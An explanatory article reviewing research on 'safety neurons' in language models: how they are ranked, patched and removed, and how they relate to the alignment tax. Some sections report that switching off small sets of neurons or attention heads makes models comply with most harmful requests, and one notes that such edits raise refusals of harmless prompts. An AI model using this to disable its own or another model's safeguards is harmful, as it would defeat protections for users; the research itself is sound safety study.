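# Safety neurons in large language models: the Tsinghua method for locating safety behavior

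## Which neurons safety training changes most

Safety neurons are the neurons in a large language model whose activity changes most when developers train the model to give harmless answers. Developers usually train a model first to predict text, then to hold conversations, and then to avoid harmful answers. This last stage can change the model's behavior a great deal, but developers can't tell directly from the finished model which of its hundreds of thousands of neurons account for the change.

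In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, posted in June 2024, Jianhui Chen, Xiaozhi Wang and colleagues at Tsinghua University set out to identify the neurons that safety training changes most. They published a revised version at NeurIPS in 2025 under the title *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*. In it, they renamed their ranking method from generation-time to inference-time activation contrasting and added a fourth model, Qwen2.5-3B. The main claim in both versions is that copying the activity of about 5% of the neurons from a safety-trained model into an unaligned one restores over 90% of the safety performance. Other researchers use the term "safety neuron" differently. For example, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, use it to mean a row or column of a weight matrix.

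### What a neuron does

Inside the model, each token has a long list of numbers attached to it, the residual stream, which the model's layers update one after another. A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each token separately. In the models that the Tsinghua group studied in 2024, the feed-forward block computes

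$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}^{\top}\big(\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big).$$

Here $x$ is the vector that enters the block. The matrices $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ each expand it into a longer vector, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each entry, and $\odot$ multiplies the two longer vectors entry by entry. $W_{\text{down}}$ shrinks the result back to the original size. In Llama2-7B, $x$ has 4,096 entries and each longer vector has 11,008.

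An MLP neuron is one entry of that intermediate vector, and its activation is the number it takes at a given token, just before the down projection. If $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $v_i$ is the matching row of $W_{\text{down}}$, the formula becomes a sum:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i v_i.$$

The row $v_i$ is the neuron's value vector, which stays the same for any text, while $a_i$ changes from token to token. A neuron can therefore only add more or less of one fixed vector to the residual stream. Llama2-7B has 352,256 neurons, 11,008 in each of its 32 layers. Mistral-7B has 458,752 and Gemma-7B has 688,128.

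### From base model to aligned model

Chen and colleagues started from the base versions of Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which had only learned to predict text. They first trained each model to imitate conversations from ShareGPT, a dataset of about 110,000 real conversations between people and AI systems. This step is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and it produces the SFT model.

Next came direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y_+$ and a rejected answer $y_-$, DPO minimizes

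$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\,\mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-\mid x)}\right).$$

$\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen copy from before DPO. The loss falls when the model makes the preferred answer more likely, and the rejected one less likely, than the frozen copy does. The constant $\beta$, which the group set to 0.1, controls how strongly the loss responds to those changes. The answer pairs came from HH-RLHF-Harmless, a dataset with 42,537 training examples. To build it, people tried to draw harmful replies from a chatbot and marked the more harmful of two replies. The model after this stage is the aligned model.

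Comparing a neuron's activations before and after training only makes sense if the same activation has the same effect in both models. Ordinary fine-tuning can change that effect because it can alter every weight, including the value vectors. The group therefore used (IA)³, a light fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and learns one scaling factor per activation. They applied it only to the feed-forward blocks, where it trains about 0.005% as many parameters as full fine-tuning. Scaling an activation by a positive factor changes the size of the neuron's contribution but keeps it in the direction of the same value vector.

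To check that such light training made the models safer, the group used the cost score, a number that a separately trained model assigns to an answer, with lower meaning safer. An answer from the Llama2 SFT model that listed pranks to play on a senile person scored 23.4, while a refusal to help steal an ambulance scored −19.6. On BeaverTails, a collection of questions for testing safety, Llama2's average score fell from 2.2 in the base model to −2.4 after SFT and −11.8 after DPO. Meta's own chat version of Llama2 scored −13.97, so the results with (IA)³ were fairly close to those of a commercial developer's safety training.

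The cost score is produced by a model. Chen and colleagues compared it with GPT-4's harmlessness ratings of the same Llama2 answers, so neither measure comes from human raters. The correlation was −0.77, which is negative because safer answers get lower cost scores but higher GPT-4 ratings. The two measures therefore share about 60% of their variance. They agree well on average but can still differ considerably on individual answers.

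### Comparing two models on the same text

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study what the parts of a neural network do, already had ways to find important neurons. In activation patching, for example, they run a model on a normal prompt and on a corrupted one, copy some activations from the normal run into the corrupted run, and check whether the correct next token becomes likely again. This works well when the right answer is a single token, but a safe response can refuse, warn or redirect in many different words, and an answer that begins politely can turn harmful later. There is also no natural pair of prompts to compare, since the difference that matters comes from training. Testing every possible group of neurons would take far too long.

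Inference-time activation contrasting compares two models instead of two prompts. The procedure begins with the SFT model writing an answer to each prompt $p$. Both the SFT model and the aligned model then process the same text, which is the prompt followed by that answer, and the researchers record every neuron's activation at every step of the answer. The change score of neuron $i$ is the root mean square of the differences:

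$$S_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p}\sum_{t=1}^{T_p}\big(a_{i,p,t}^{\text{SFT}} - a_{i,p,t}^{\text{aligned}}\big)^2}.$$

Here $T_p$ is the number of tokens in the answer to prompt $p$, and $N$ is the total number of answer tokens across all prompts. The two $a$ terms are the neuron's activations in the two models at the position that predicts answer token $t$. For the first answer token, that position is the last token of the prompt. Chen and colleagues used 200 prompts from HH-RLHF-Harmless and allowed up to 256 tokens per answer, which gave about 40,000 activations for each neuron.

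Both models process the same text, so any difference in a neuron's activation must come from training. If each model processed its own answer, the tenth token might be "sorry" in one and "glue" in the other, and the activation would differ simply because the words did. The drawback is that the aligned model processes an answer it might never have written.

If a neuron's activation differs between the models by 0.3, 0.4, 0 and 0 over four tokens, the squared differences are 0.09, 0.16, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.0625, and the change score is the square root of that, 0.25. A neuron that differs by 0.1 at every token scores 0.1 and ranks lower. Because the differences are squared, a few large ones raise the score more than a steady difference with the same average. For example, a neuron that differs by 0.175 at every token has the same average difference as the first neuron but scores only 0.175.

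The score measures the absolute size of a change in activation, regardless of direction. If training increases two neurons' activations by 10%, one with a typical activation of 5 changes by 0.5 and one with a typical activation of 0.1 changes by 0.01. A neuron that is usually very active can therefore rank high after a modest proportional change. A high rank shows only that training changed the neuron's activation a lot, and a separate test is needed to show whether the neuron matters for safety.

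### Checks on the method

The group tried other ways of ranking the neurons. For each ranking, they took the top 20,000 neurons and copied their activations from the aligned Llama2 into the base or SFT model while it wrote its answers, a technique they call dynamic activation patching. The table gives the answers' average cost scores on BeaverTails and on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests.

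| Tokens used for the ranking | Base, BeaverTails | Base, HarmBench | SFT, BeaverTails | SFT, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patching | 2.2 | 8.0 | −2.4 | 5.0 |
| Generated answer | −7.16 | −4.73 | −12.02 | −7.96 |
| All prompt tokens | −4.19 | −2.62 | −9.23 | −2.95 |
| Last prompt token only | −1.77 | 4.51 | −11.34 | −7.99 |

For the SFT model, the last prompt token alone gives a ranking almost as good as the whole answer does, but for the base model its ranking is much worse. Generated tokens give good results in both models, which supports the group's choice to use them, though their advantage is more in reliability than in peak performance. Gemma's results in this test were unexpected, and Chen and colleagues could only suggest that its different architecture was responsible.

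Which model wrote the text matters less than which models are compared. When the group compared the SFT and aligned models on the aligned model's answers, the patched SFT model scored −11.80 on BeaverTails, against −12.02 with the SFT model's own answers. Ranking neurons by comparing the base and aligned models on the base model's text improved the patched base model's score to −10.41, from −7.16 with the standard ranking, but worsened the patched SFT model's score to −10.29. The best list of neurons thus depends partly on the starting model, presumably because a comparison with the base model also picks up changes from conversational training.

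### What the ranking looks like

Safety training changed few neurons by much. In Llama2, Chen and colleagues counted 876 neurons with a change score above 0.1, about a quarter of one percent of the 341,248 they gave as the total (which corresponds to 31 of the model's 32 layers). Their working definition of safety neurons is the 20,000 with the highest change scores, because patching about that many recovered over 90% of the aligned model's safety. The 20,000th neuron scores about 0.035 in all three models. The top 20,000 make up 5.7% of the neurons in Llama2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma.

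In Llama2 and Mistral, the safety neurons are spread over many layers but lie mostly in the deep ones, with lower-ranked neurons somewhat closer to the middle. This pattern may partly reflect accumulated differences, since a change in an early layer alters the input to every later layer. Gemma is similar in size to the other two models, but its safety neurons are mainly in the first and last layers, with the highest-ranked ones in shallow layers. The group again suggested architecture as the reason, since Gemma has fewer layers, much wider feed-forward blocks and a different activation function.

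The ranking is very stable when the training is repeated. The group trained five SFT and aligned models with different random seeds, which control the random choices during training. The sets of safety neurons overlapped by more than 95%. The rank correlation, which equals 100% when two rankings have the same order, was also above 95%. The neurons are therefore not an accident of one training run. This was a fairly easy test, though, because every run used the same data, frozen weights and training method.

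Different data may be a harder test than different seeds. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (February 2026) tested four methods for locating the parts of a model responsible for safety and found that the regions they identified with different datasets had only low to moderate overlap. Researchers also disagree about what such a region is: some look for individual weights, others for neurons or runs of consecutive layers. The result does not directly contradict the 95% figure for agreement across seeds, but that figure is not evidence of agreement across datasets.

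From the stability result and their patching experiments, Chen and colleagues concluded that safety neurons already exist in the base model and that safety training uses them. Part of this conclusion follows from the set-up, because (IA)³ cannot create new value vectors, so any improvement had to come from existing neurons. The experiments also show that rescaling these neurons is enough to make a model much safer.

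### What the top neurons promote

A value vector can be roughly translated into words. Multiplying it by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final vector into token probabilities gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. When the neuron's activation is positive, it makes the highest-scoring tokens more likely. One might expect the top safety neurons to promote words like "sorry" or "illegal".

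Chen and colleagues listed the tokens that the top neurons in Llama2 promote most and found no safety-related content among them. One neuron in layer 28 promotes "sugar", "mouth" and "flesh". In layer 30, one neuron promotes "and", "this" and "with", and another promotes closing brackets. Other neurons have top tokens with no evident theme.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, had found neurons that were much easier to interpret. They studied toxic language in GPT-2, a smaller and older model, and later in Llama2. They trained a simple classifier on 561,808 online comments, and it separated toxic from non-toxic text with 94% accuracy. The classifier gave them a direction in the residual stream that represents toxicity, and they looked for the value vectors closest to it. Many of these promoted swear words and insults. Subtracting just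 one of them from GPT-2's last layer cut the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305. DPO cut the score to 0.208 while leaving the toxic value vectors almost unchanged. In GPT-2, the activations of the corresponding neurons fell instead.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the two results differ because safety covers much more than avoiding toxic words. That is plausible, but the way each group chose its neurons could explain the difference by itself. Lee and colleagues selected neurons whose value vectors resembled toxicity, so they were bound to find toxic words. The Tsinghua method ranks neurons by how much training changed them, regardless of what they promote.

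Later work suggests that the toxic-word neurons explain only a small part of DPO's effect, even on toxicity. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2025), Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, took the 256 neurons most closely aligned with toxicity in each of four models and set their activations to the average values after DPO. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 and only 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B. Most of the reduction in toxicity came from shifts spread across a majority of the MLP neurons. If safety training works similarly, it is not surprising that the most-changed neurons promote brackets and conjunctions, since each may contribute a little to a combined effect that no single value vector reveals. But such a widespread effect is also harder to reconcile with the idea that 5% of neurons account for most of the safety behavior.

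A weakness of the Tsinghua set-up is that it does not show how fine-tuning all of a model's weights, as developers often do, would affect safety neurons. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, but cite Lee and colleagues' finding that DPO barely alters value vectors as a reason to think that neurons may keep their meaning in that case too. They also acknowledge that they identified which neurons affect safety but not how those neurons do it, which leaves the food words and brackets unexplained.

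## Whether those neurons cause safe answers, and on which tests

Chen and colleagues tested whether the neurons with high change scores make answers safer. They copied those neurons' activations from the aligned model into models without safety training, then scored those models' answers.

### Copying activations during an answer

Ordinary activation patching intervenes in the prediction of a single token. Dynamic activation patching repeats the intervention for every token of an answer. It needs a donor, here the aligned model, and a recipient, which is either the SFT model or the base model. Each new token takes three steps:

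1. The donor processes the prompt and everything the recipient has written so far, and the researchers save the activations of the chosen neurons.
2. The recipient processes the same text, but the saved activations replace its own at the chosen neurons. All its other neurons work as usual.
3. The recipient predicts the next token, the researchers add it to the text, and the cycle starts again.

The donor doesn't generate any of the answer's words, but it processes the answer as the recipient generates it. If the recipient starts to list the steps of a burglary, the donor's activations reflect that, and so do the values copied from them.

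*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* measures the result as a causal effect. This is the patched model's gain in safety divided by the aligned model's gain:

$$C = \frac{\bar F_{\text{patched}} - \bar F_{\text{recipient}}}{\bar F_{\text{aligned}} - \bar F_{\text{recipient}}}$$

Each $\bar F$ is a model's average cost score over the test prompts. A causal effect of 1 means patching closes the whole gap between the recipient and the aligned model, and 0 means it closes none. The value can exceed 1 if the patched model's answers are safer than the aligned model's.

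### How few neurons are enough

Chen and colleagues point out that copying enough activations always restores the aligned model's safety, so the important question is how few neurons are enough. They patched more and more neurons, starting with those that had the highest change scores. At about 20,000 neurons, or 3% to 6% of the total, the SFT models had recovered most of the aligned models' safety. Safety improved gradually as more neurons were patched, so 20,000 is a convenient cutoff rather than a natural boundary between safety neurons and the rest.

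As a control, the group patched 20,000 random neurons, with the same number in each layer as the safety neurons. This had no visible effect on safety. The safety neurons' effect differed significantly from that of random neurons in every comparison (p-values from $1.15 \times 10^{-6}$ to $1.67 \times 10^{-18}$). The group also patched consecutive blocks of 20,000 neurons from further down the ranking, and the effect faded quickly as the change scores fell.

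These controls show that not just any 20,000 neurons would have the same effect, but they are easier to pass than they look, because random neurons and neurons far down the ranking usually have almost the same activation in both models, so copying them changes almost nothing. A harder control would use neurons whose activations differ just as much between two models for a reason unrelated to safety.

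In one experiment, the group ranked neurons again using prompts about safety, helpfulness or reasoning, and patched each resulting set. The sets from safety prompts made the answers safest. So the neurons identified by the change score depend on the kind of prompt, though every ranking still compared the same two models.

The aligned model runs in full at every step, so an activation copied from layer 28 reflects that model's computation in all earlier layers, including neurons outside the top 20,000. In Llama2 and Mistral, most safety neurons are in deep layers, so some of them may pass on a result already computed elsewhere in the aligned model.

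### Transfer to other prompts

Chen and colleagues ranked the neurons on HH-RLHF-Harmless and tested them on 200 prompts from each of four other sets: BeaverTails, HarmBench, RedTeam, and JailBreakLLMs. RedTeam contains prompts people wrote to provoke harmful answers, and JailBreakLLMs has prompts designed to get around safety training, collected from four online platforms.

Mistral's SFT model, for example, has an average cost score of 3.7 on HarmBench, and the aligned model scores −6.1, a difference of 9.8 points. Patching lowers the SFT model's score by 8.0 points, to −4.3, which is a causal effect of 82%. The table shows the causal effects calculated this way from all the cost scores in the 2024 version.

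| Patched model | BeaverTails | RedTeam | HarmBench | JailBreakLLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2, SFT | 102% | 104% | 81% | 80% |
| Mistral, SFT | 97% | 87% | 82% | 74% |
| Gemma, SFT | 81% | 67% | 71% | 77% |
| Llama2, base | 67% | 64% | 67% | 81% |
| Mistral, base | 66% | 62% | 132% | 101% |
| Gemma, base | 63% | 64% | 46% | 74% |

Patching helps in every case, and usually a lot. But only three of the twelve SFT results reach 90%, and the mean of all twelve is about 84%. The claim of over 90% fits the raw scores better. On BeaverTails, the patched SFT models reach 102%, 99% and 93% of the aligned models' scores. Comparing raw scores overstates the effect of patching, though, because the SFT models don't start from zero. Gemma's SFT model scores −8.2 before patching, which is already 60% of the aligned model's −13.6.

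The SFT models' average causal effect is 93% on BeaverTails, 86% on RedTeam, and about 77% on both HarmBench and JailBreakLLMs. The neurons clearly affect safety on prompts beyond those used to find them, but somewhat less on the last two sets.

For the base models the mean is about 74%, with a much wider spread. Mistral's 132% on HarmBench comes from an unusually small gap, since its base model scored −1.1 there and conversational training made it worse. The standard ranking also disadvantages the base models. When the ranking instead compared the base and aligned models directly, Llama2's causal effect on BeaverTails rose from 67% to 90%.

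To check for damage to general ability, the group measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity shows how badly a model predicts real text, so lower is better. Patching raised it by at most 0.1 in the SFT models and by 0.2 to 0.5 in the base models. In Llama2, the patched base model was slightly worse than the aligned model, at 5.6 against 5.5. These increases are small, but perplexity doesn't measure whether a model has begun to refuse harmless requests, which it can do in perfectly good English.

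"Transfer" here means transfer from one set of prompts to another. The activations always come from an aligned copy of the same model, which must run alongside the recipient for every token. Chen and colleagues list this dependence as a limitation. The experiments don't show that safety neurons found in one model can make a different model safer, or that anyone can use them without first safety training a model.

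### What the training method decides in advance

The main objection to the Tsinghua result is that the group applied (IA)³, the light fine-tuning method, only to the MLP neurons. Training could therefore adjust only one scaling factor per neuron and could not change the attention weights.

The base, SFT and aligned models differ only in their MLP weights, so safety training had to work through MLP neurons. Finding its effects there is therefore no evidence that safety naturally resides in them. Copying every MLP activation from the aligned model would also reproduce its answers exactly, which guarantees a causal effect of 100% when all the neurons are patched. The substantive finding is that patching a small fraction of them produces most of that effect.

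That finding is still substantial, because training could have spread its effect evenly over all the neurons and didn't. But the number could be quite different if training could also change attention. Neurons would probably keep their meaning under less restricted training, since in the four models that Yang and colleagues studied, each value vector after DPO had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the same vector before, where 1 means an identical direction. That similarity doesn't show whether the same neurons would account for the effect of training.

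Researchers could also use (IA)³ to test whether the top neurons produce safe behavior or only pass it on. They could give the SFT model the aligned model's learned factors for the 20,000 neurons, then run it without patching in the aligned model's activations. If it became about as safe as the patched model, the decision to answer safely would not depend on computation in the aligned model's other neurons.

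### Neurons found by removal

Zhao and colleagues looked for safety neurons in finished chat models and got very different results. They define a neuron as a row or column of a weight matrix, in either the attention or the feed-forward blocks. They gave a model a set of harmful requests and estimated how much a layer's output would change if they set a neuron's weights to zero. They called it a safety neuron if the change exceeded a threshold on every request.

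The researchers then switched these neurons off. The table shows the average share of harmful requests that each model complied with. They judged compliance by keywords in the answers.

| Model | Unchanged | Random neurons off | Safety neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 4.2% | 6.0% | 87.2% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 19.0% | 21.9% | 82.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 36.7% | 38.6% | 86.5% |

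Switching off only about 0.5% of the neurons lowered average scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics by no more than three points. In Llama2-7B-Chat, 77% of the safety neurons were in attention blocks, and switching off the safety neurons in the first ten layers was nearly enough to destroy the model's safety. The Tsinghua neurons, by contrast, are all in feed-forward blocks, and in the same family of models they are mostly in deep layers.

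Patching tests whether adding the activity of a set of neurons is sufficient to make an unsafe model safe, while removal tests whether a safe model needs those neurons to stay safe. If a model has two separate routes to a refusal and either works alone, activating one is sufficient to produce refusals, but neither is necessary because the other still works when one is removed. Neurons can also be necessary but not sufficient. For example, some neurons in an early layer might help the model recognize what a request is about. Without them it may no longer refuse, but copying their activity into a model that has never learned to refuse won't make it do so.

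The Tsinghua group replied in their 2025 version that neuron sets from methods like Zhao and colleagues' have little causal effect under patching. This criticism is weaker than it sounds, because patching can only transfer differences between two models. A neuron that is essential both before and after safety training may hardly differ between them, so it would score low even if every refusal depended on it. The removal results are also open to question, since setting weights to zero can disturb a model in ways unrelated to safety, but Zhao and colleagues' random control and ability tests make general damage an unlikely explanation.

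They also have evidence that comes closer to showing that safety neurons are sufficient for safe answers. Their method, SN-Tune, trains only the safety neurons, using just 50 examples of refusals. It cut the average success rate of attacks on the Llama2-7B base model from 98.8% to 5.3%, and on Llama3-8B-Instruct from 65.5% to 2.0%, without lowering average ability scores. So two sets of neurons that differ in kind and location can each make a model much safer, one by having activations copied into it and the other by being trained.

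Zhao and colleagues also found that safety neurons for different languages typically overlapped by less than 30%. *Who Transfers Safety?*, a 2026 paper, instead identifies a very small set of neurons that regulates safety across languages. The overlap may depend as much on how researchers select the neurons as on the model.

### Five percent of the neurons or half of them

Yang and colleagues traced only a small part of DPO's effect to the neurons most closely aligned with toxicity. They then sorted neurons into four groups by whether their value vectors pointed toward or away from toxicity and whether their activations were positive or negative before training. In each group they kept the neurons whose contribution to toxicity fell during DPO. Together, the neurons they kept make up slightly more than half of all MLP neurons.

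Patching all four groups closed about 85% of the toxicity gap in Llama-3.1-8B and 94% in Gemma-2-2B. In GPT-2 and Mistral-7B, the patched models were less toxic than the DPO models.

The finding that so many neurons contribute conflicts only partly with the Tsinghua result. The toxicity-aligned neurons are a poor proxy for the Tsinghua set, because there are just 256 of them and Yang and colleagues chose them for their direction, regardless of how much training had changed them. Half the neurons together match DPO, but a well-chosen 5% might match it too. Toxic language is also only one part of what safety training addresses.

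The patching methods also differ. Yang and colleagues fixed each neuron at its average activation after DPO, using the same value at every token. Dynamic activation patching instead copies a new value at each token from a donor model that has processed the text so far. These values can carry much more information, which may partly explain why 20,000 neurons were enough for Chen and colleagues. Both results can be true if training shifts most neurons slightly and the neurons that change most account for much of the combined effect. If so, patching 5% of neurons is enough to transfer safe behavior, though far more neurons could help produce it.

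### Stricter tests in 2026

Removal experiments are hard to interpret because a model can compensate for missing parts. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, designed their search around this problem, using ten models that accept both images and text. First they selected neurons whose activity distinguished harmful requests that the model refused from safe requests that it answered. Then they set each selected neuron to its average value on safe requests, which disturbs the model less than setting it to zero, and measured how much this lowered the probability that the model would open with a refusal.

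The researchers confirmed a candidate neuron only if its effect stood out from those of 300 control neurons, drawn from the same layers in similar proportions. They corrected for the number of candidates tested, so that no more than about 5% of the confirmed neurons should be false positives. They then held the confirmed neurons at their safe averages and searched again, for three rounds in all, to find backup neurons that had been inactive while the main ones worked.

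For text, this search found 48 to 130 neurons per model, around 0.01% of the total. The first round found only 38% to 78% of them. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for instance, the three rounds found 76, 22 and 7 neurons. Suppressing the full set cut refusals by 9 to 33 percentage points on requests like those used in the search, and by 2 to 21 points on a separate dataset. Most refusals therefore remained in many of the models. In some models, suppression mainly removed stock phrases such as "I cannot" and left much of the decision to refuse intact.

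Although the search included attention, the text neurons were concentrated in the feed-forward blocks of middle layers. This matches Chen and colleagues' finding on the type of component but differs from both earlier studies on depth.

*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used gradient descent to learn which attention heads and neurons a model needs for safe behavior. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, removing 3.03% of the heads and 0.79% of the neurons raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0.8% to 96.9%. Removing heads alone, even 8.89% of them, raised it only to 60.2%. This is strong evidence that the components are necessary for safe behavior, and it suggests that safe behavior does not depend on attention heads alone.

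To test sufficiency, Yu and colleagues ran a circuit of about 1% of the model's parts by itself, and no harmful request succeeded. This result is much less convincing, since a fragment of a model may be unable to give harmful help only because it can't do much of anything. They identify this problem in another experiment, where the success rate was zero because the model had collapsed.

In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) compared methods of choosing neurons. They treated rows of weight matrices as neurons and tried to create refusals by removing rows that promote compliance. Two of the methods, layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients, trace a model's output back to the parts that contributed to it. On Llama-3.1-8B, removing 2% of the rows chosen by layer-wise relevance propagation produced refusals to 81% of requests involving hate, compared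 with 27% for random rows from the same layers. Unlike the random neurons in the Tsinghua control, these random rows could have had a large effect, because the experiment deleted them.

Their results show that a stable ranking can be badly wrong. Ranking rows by average activation gave almost the same order from 8 text samples as from 128, yet removing the 30% it ranked least important wrecked the model, and using the method to create refusals reduced them instead. So the 95% agreement between Chen and colleagues' training runs can't replace their patching test. Low perplexity is also only limited evidence that an edit did no harm. The edits that worked best against hate and crime barely changed perplexity, but they raised the refusal rate from 30% to between 57% and 88% on a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

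The third result is that the two tracing methods shared only 3% to 6% of their top-ranked rows, yet both sets produced refusals. Many different sets can evidently be sufficient, so passing a sufficiency test does not show that a set is the mechanism behind refusal. Eswar and colleagues cite the Tsinghua paper but do not test its ranking, so it is unknown how many other sets of 20,000 neurons would have worked equally well.

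## Why safety training may cost helpfulness: the shared-neuron explanation

Developers often find that safety training makes a model less helpful. Chen and colleagues think the safety neurons they identified can explain why. When they trained a model for helpfulness instead of safety, many of the neurons that changed most were the same, but their activations differed from those produced by safety training. According to this explanation, making a model safer reduces its helpfulness because the two goals require different activations from the same neurons.

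### Two meanings of "alignment tax"

People use the term "alignment tax" for two different costs. One is a loss of general ability. If $A$ is a model's score on a test of, say, reading or mathematics, the tax is the drop in that score after alignment training:

$$\text{tax} = A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{after}}.$$

Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, measured a similar loss in GPT-3, whose scores fell on several reading comprehension and translation tests. They recovered much of the loss by mixing some ordinary text prediction back into the training. Askell and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, found that lighter interventions did not make large models perform worse.

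The alignment tax can even be negative, meaning that alignment training makes a model more capable. Anthropic reported this result for its large models in 2022, and the LessWrong essay *The case for a negative alignment tax* gives training on human feedback as an example. One critic replied that this training rewards helpful answers as well as harmless ones, so the gains may come entirely from the helpful ones.

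Safety training can also trade helpfulness for harmlessness. A model that learns to refuse dangerous requests may also refuse innocent ones or give vaguer answers. This can happen without any loss of ability. For example, the model may know how to kill a frozen computer process but decline to explain. Chen and colleagues study this trade-off, although the two papers they cite for it, one by Askell and one by Ouyang, deal mainly with lost ability.

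### Training the same model for other goals

To see which neurons other kinds of training change, the Tsinghua group ran DPO on seven preference datasets and ranked the neurons by change score after each run. The last column of the table gives the estimated number of model updates, assuming the group always used its published settings of three passes through the data and 120 examples per update.

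| Goal | Dataset | Training examples | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | HH-RLHF-Harmless | 42,537 | 1,063 |
| Safety | RewardBench-Safety | 740 | 19 |
| Helpfulness | HH-RLHF-Helpful | 43,835 | 1,096 |
| Helpfulness | Stanford Human Preferences | 348,718 | 8,718 |
| Reasoning | RewardBench-Reasoning | 984 | 25 |
| Reasoning | H4 Stack Exchange | 18,726 | 468 |
| Information extraction | IEFeedback | 6,756 | 169 |

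In Llama2, the safety and helpfulness rankings correlated strongly with one another, and much less with the reasoning and extraction rankings. Mistral gave similar results, but in Gemma the RewardBench-Safety ranking did not fit the pattern. Chen and colleagues thought this was because the dataset was too small to train a model with so many neurons.

That is plausible, since 19 updates is very little training. But RewardBench-Reasoning is almost as small, so its low correlation might also come from too little training. The Llama2 results are some evidence against this, because the RewardBench-Safety ranking fit the pattern despite the small dataset, while the Stack Exchange ranking had a low correlation even with a much larger dataset. The difference between reasoning and safety is probably real, at least in Llama2.

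The low correlations also help to rule out the possibility that the high ones arise simply because the change score favors neurons that are always very active. If that were the cause, the reasoning rankings should agree too.

Any training on conversational preferences might change these same neurons, and this possibility is harder to rule out. The safety and helpfulness datasets both consist largely of open-ended questions and answers in everyday language, while the Stack Exchange data is technical and information extraction calls for structured output. The shared neurons might control tone, length or directness. Researchers could test this by training a model to prefer, for example, formal answers over casual ones and checking whether the same neurons change.

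### Swapping the activations

About 15,000 neurons were among the most changed both after training on HH-RLHF-Harmless and after training on HH-RLHF-Helpful. If each list contained the usual 20,000, the lists shared three quarters of their neurons. Chen and colleagues used dynamic activation patching to copy the activations of these shared neurons from the helpfulness-trained model into the safety-trained one, then did the reverse. They tested the patched models on BeaverTails, measuring harm with the cost score and helpfulness with a second trained model. The table shows the changes reported in the 2024 version.

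| Model | Activations copied | Change in cost score | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2 | Helpful into safe | +9.7 | +9.3 |
| Llama2 | Safe into helpful | −12.9 | −3.5 |
| Mistral | Helpful into safe | +7.4 | +7.3 |
| Mistral | Safe into helpful | −11.9 | −1.1 |
| Gemma | Helpful into safe | +2.8 | +2.1 |
| Gemma | Safe into helpful | −8.3 | −2.9 |

In all three models, patching in activations from the helpfulness-trained model made answers more helpful and more harmful, and patching in activations from the safety-trained model did the reverse. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* notes that intervening on a model's internal activity often reduces its abilities, but such damage can't explain the whole pattern because it would not make the safety-trained model more helpful.

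In Mistral, however, the trade is very uneven. Copying activations from the helpfulness-trained model into the safety-trained one raised helpfulness by 7.3 points, which suggests that the helpfulness-trained model was ahead by at least about that much. When the helpfulness-trained model received the safety activations instead, it lost only 1.1 points of helpfulness, while its cost score fell by 11.9, meaning its responses became much safer. If the two goals competed for these neurons, the model should have lost most of its lead in helpfulness. The same asymmetry is weaker in Llama2 and absent in Gemma.

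### Whether the conflict causes the tax

The argument of Chen and colleagues has three premises:

1. Training for safety and training for helpfulness change mostly the same neurons.
2. The two goals need different activations in those neurons.
3. Swapping the activations trades one quality for the other.

They conclude that the alignment tax comes from this conflict, and the 2025 version keeps that explanation.

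The swap supports the conclusion less than it seems to, partly because a helpful answer to a BeaverTails question can be harmful, as when the question asks for burglary tips. Any change that made the model comply more often would tend to raise both scores, whichever neurons were responsible. A fairer test would measure helpfulness on ordinary requests, such as the roughly 1,000 general prompts in LIMA, which the group used in another experiment.

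The result is also close to what one would expect from the earlier patching experiments. If patching transfers helpfulness as well as it transferred safety, copying 15,000 of the most-changed neurons should make any recipient behave more like its donor, and these two donors behave differently. To show that the shared neurons are special, the group would need to compare them with neurons that only one kind of training changed.

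The experiment also leaves open whether safety and helpfulness *need* different activations, since it only shows that two separately trained models have them. A neuron can take one value on a request for bomb-making instructions and another on a request for a recipe, so the goals conflict only if they require different values on the same request. (IA)³ may exaggerate this conflict because its scaling factors are the same for every request. If safety requires a neuron to be 20% more active on dangerous requests, the factor makes it 20% more active on recipe requests too. Changes in earlier layers can partly compensate, but full fine-tuning is much more flexible because it can also change the weights that determine when a neuron becomes active.

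Finally, the swap compares a safety-trained model with a helpfulness-trained one. The safety-trained model could be less helpful than the helpfulness-trained model and still be more helpful than the SFT model from which both started. In that case, safety training would have improved helpfulness, but by less than helpfulness training did. The shared-neuron explanation also does little to explain why a model might get worse at mathematics, since the neuron rankings for reasoning and safety have little in common.

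### A test in reward models

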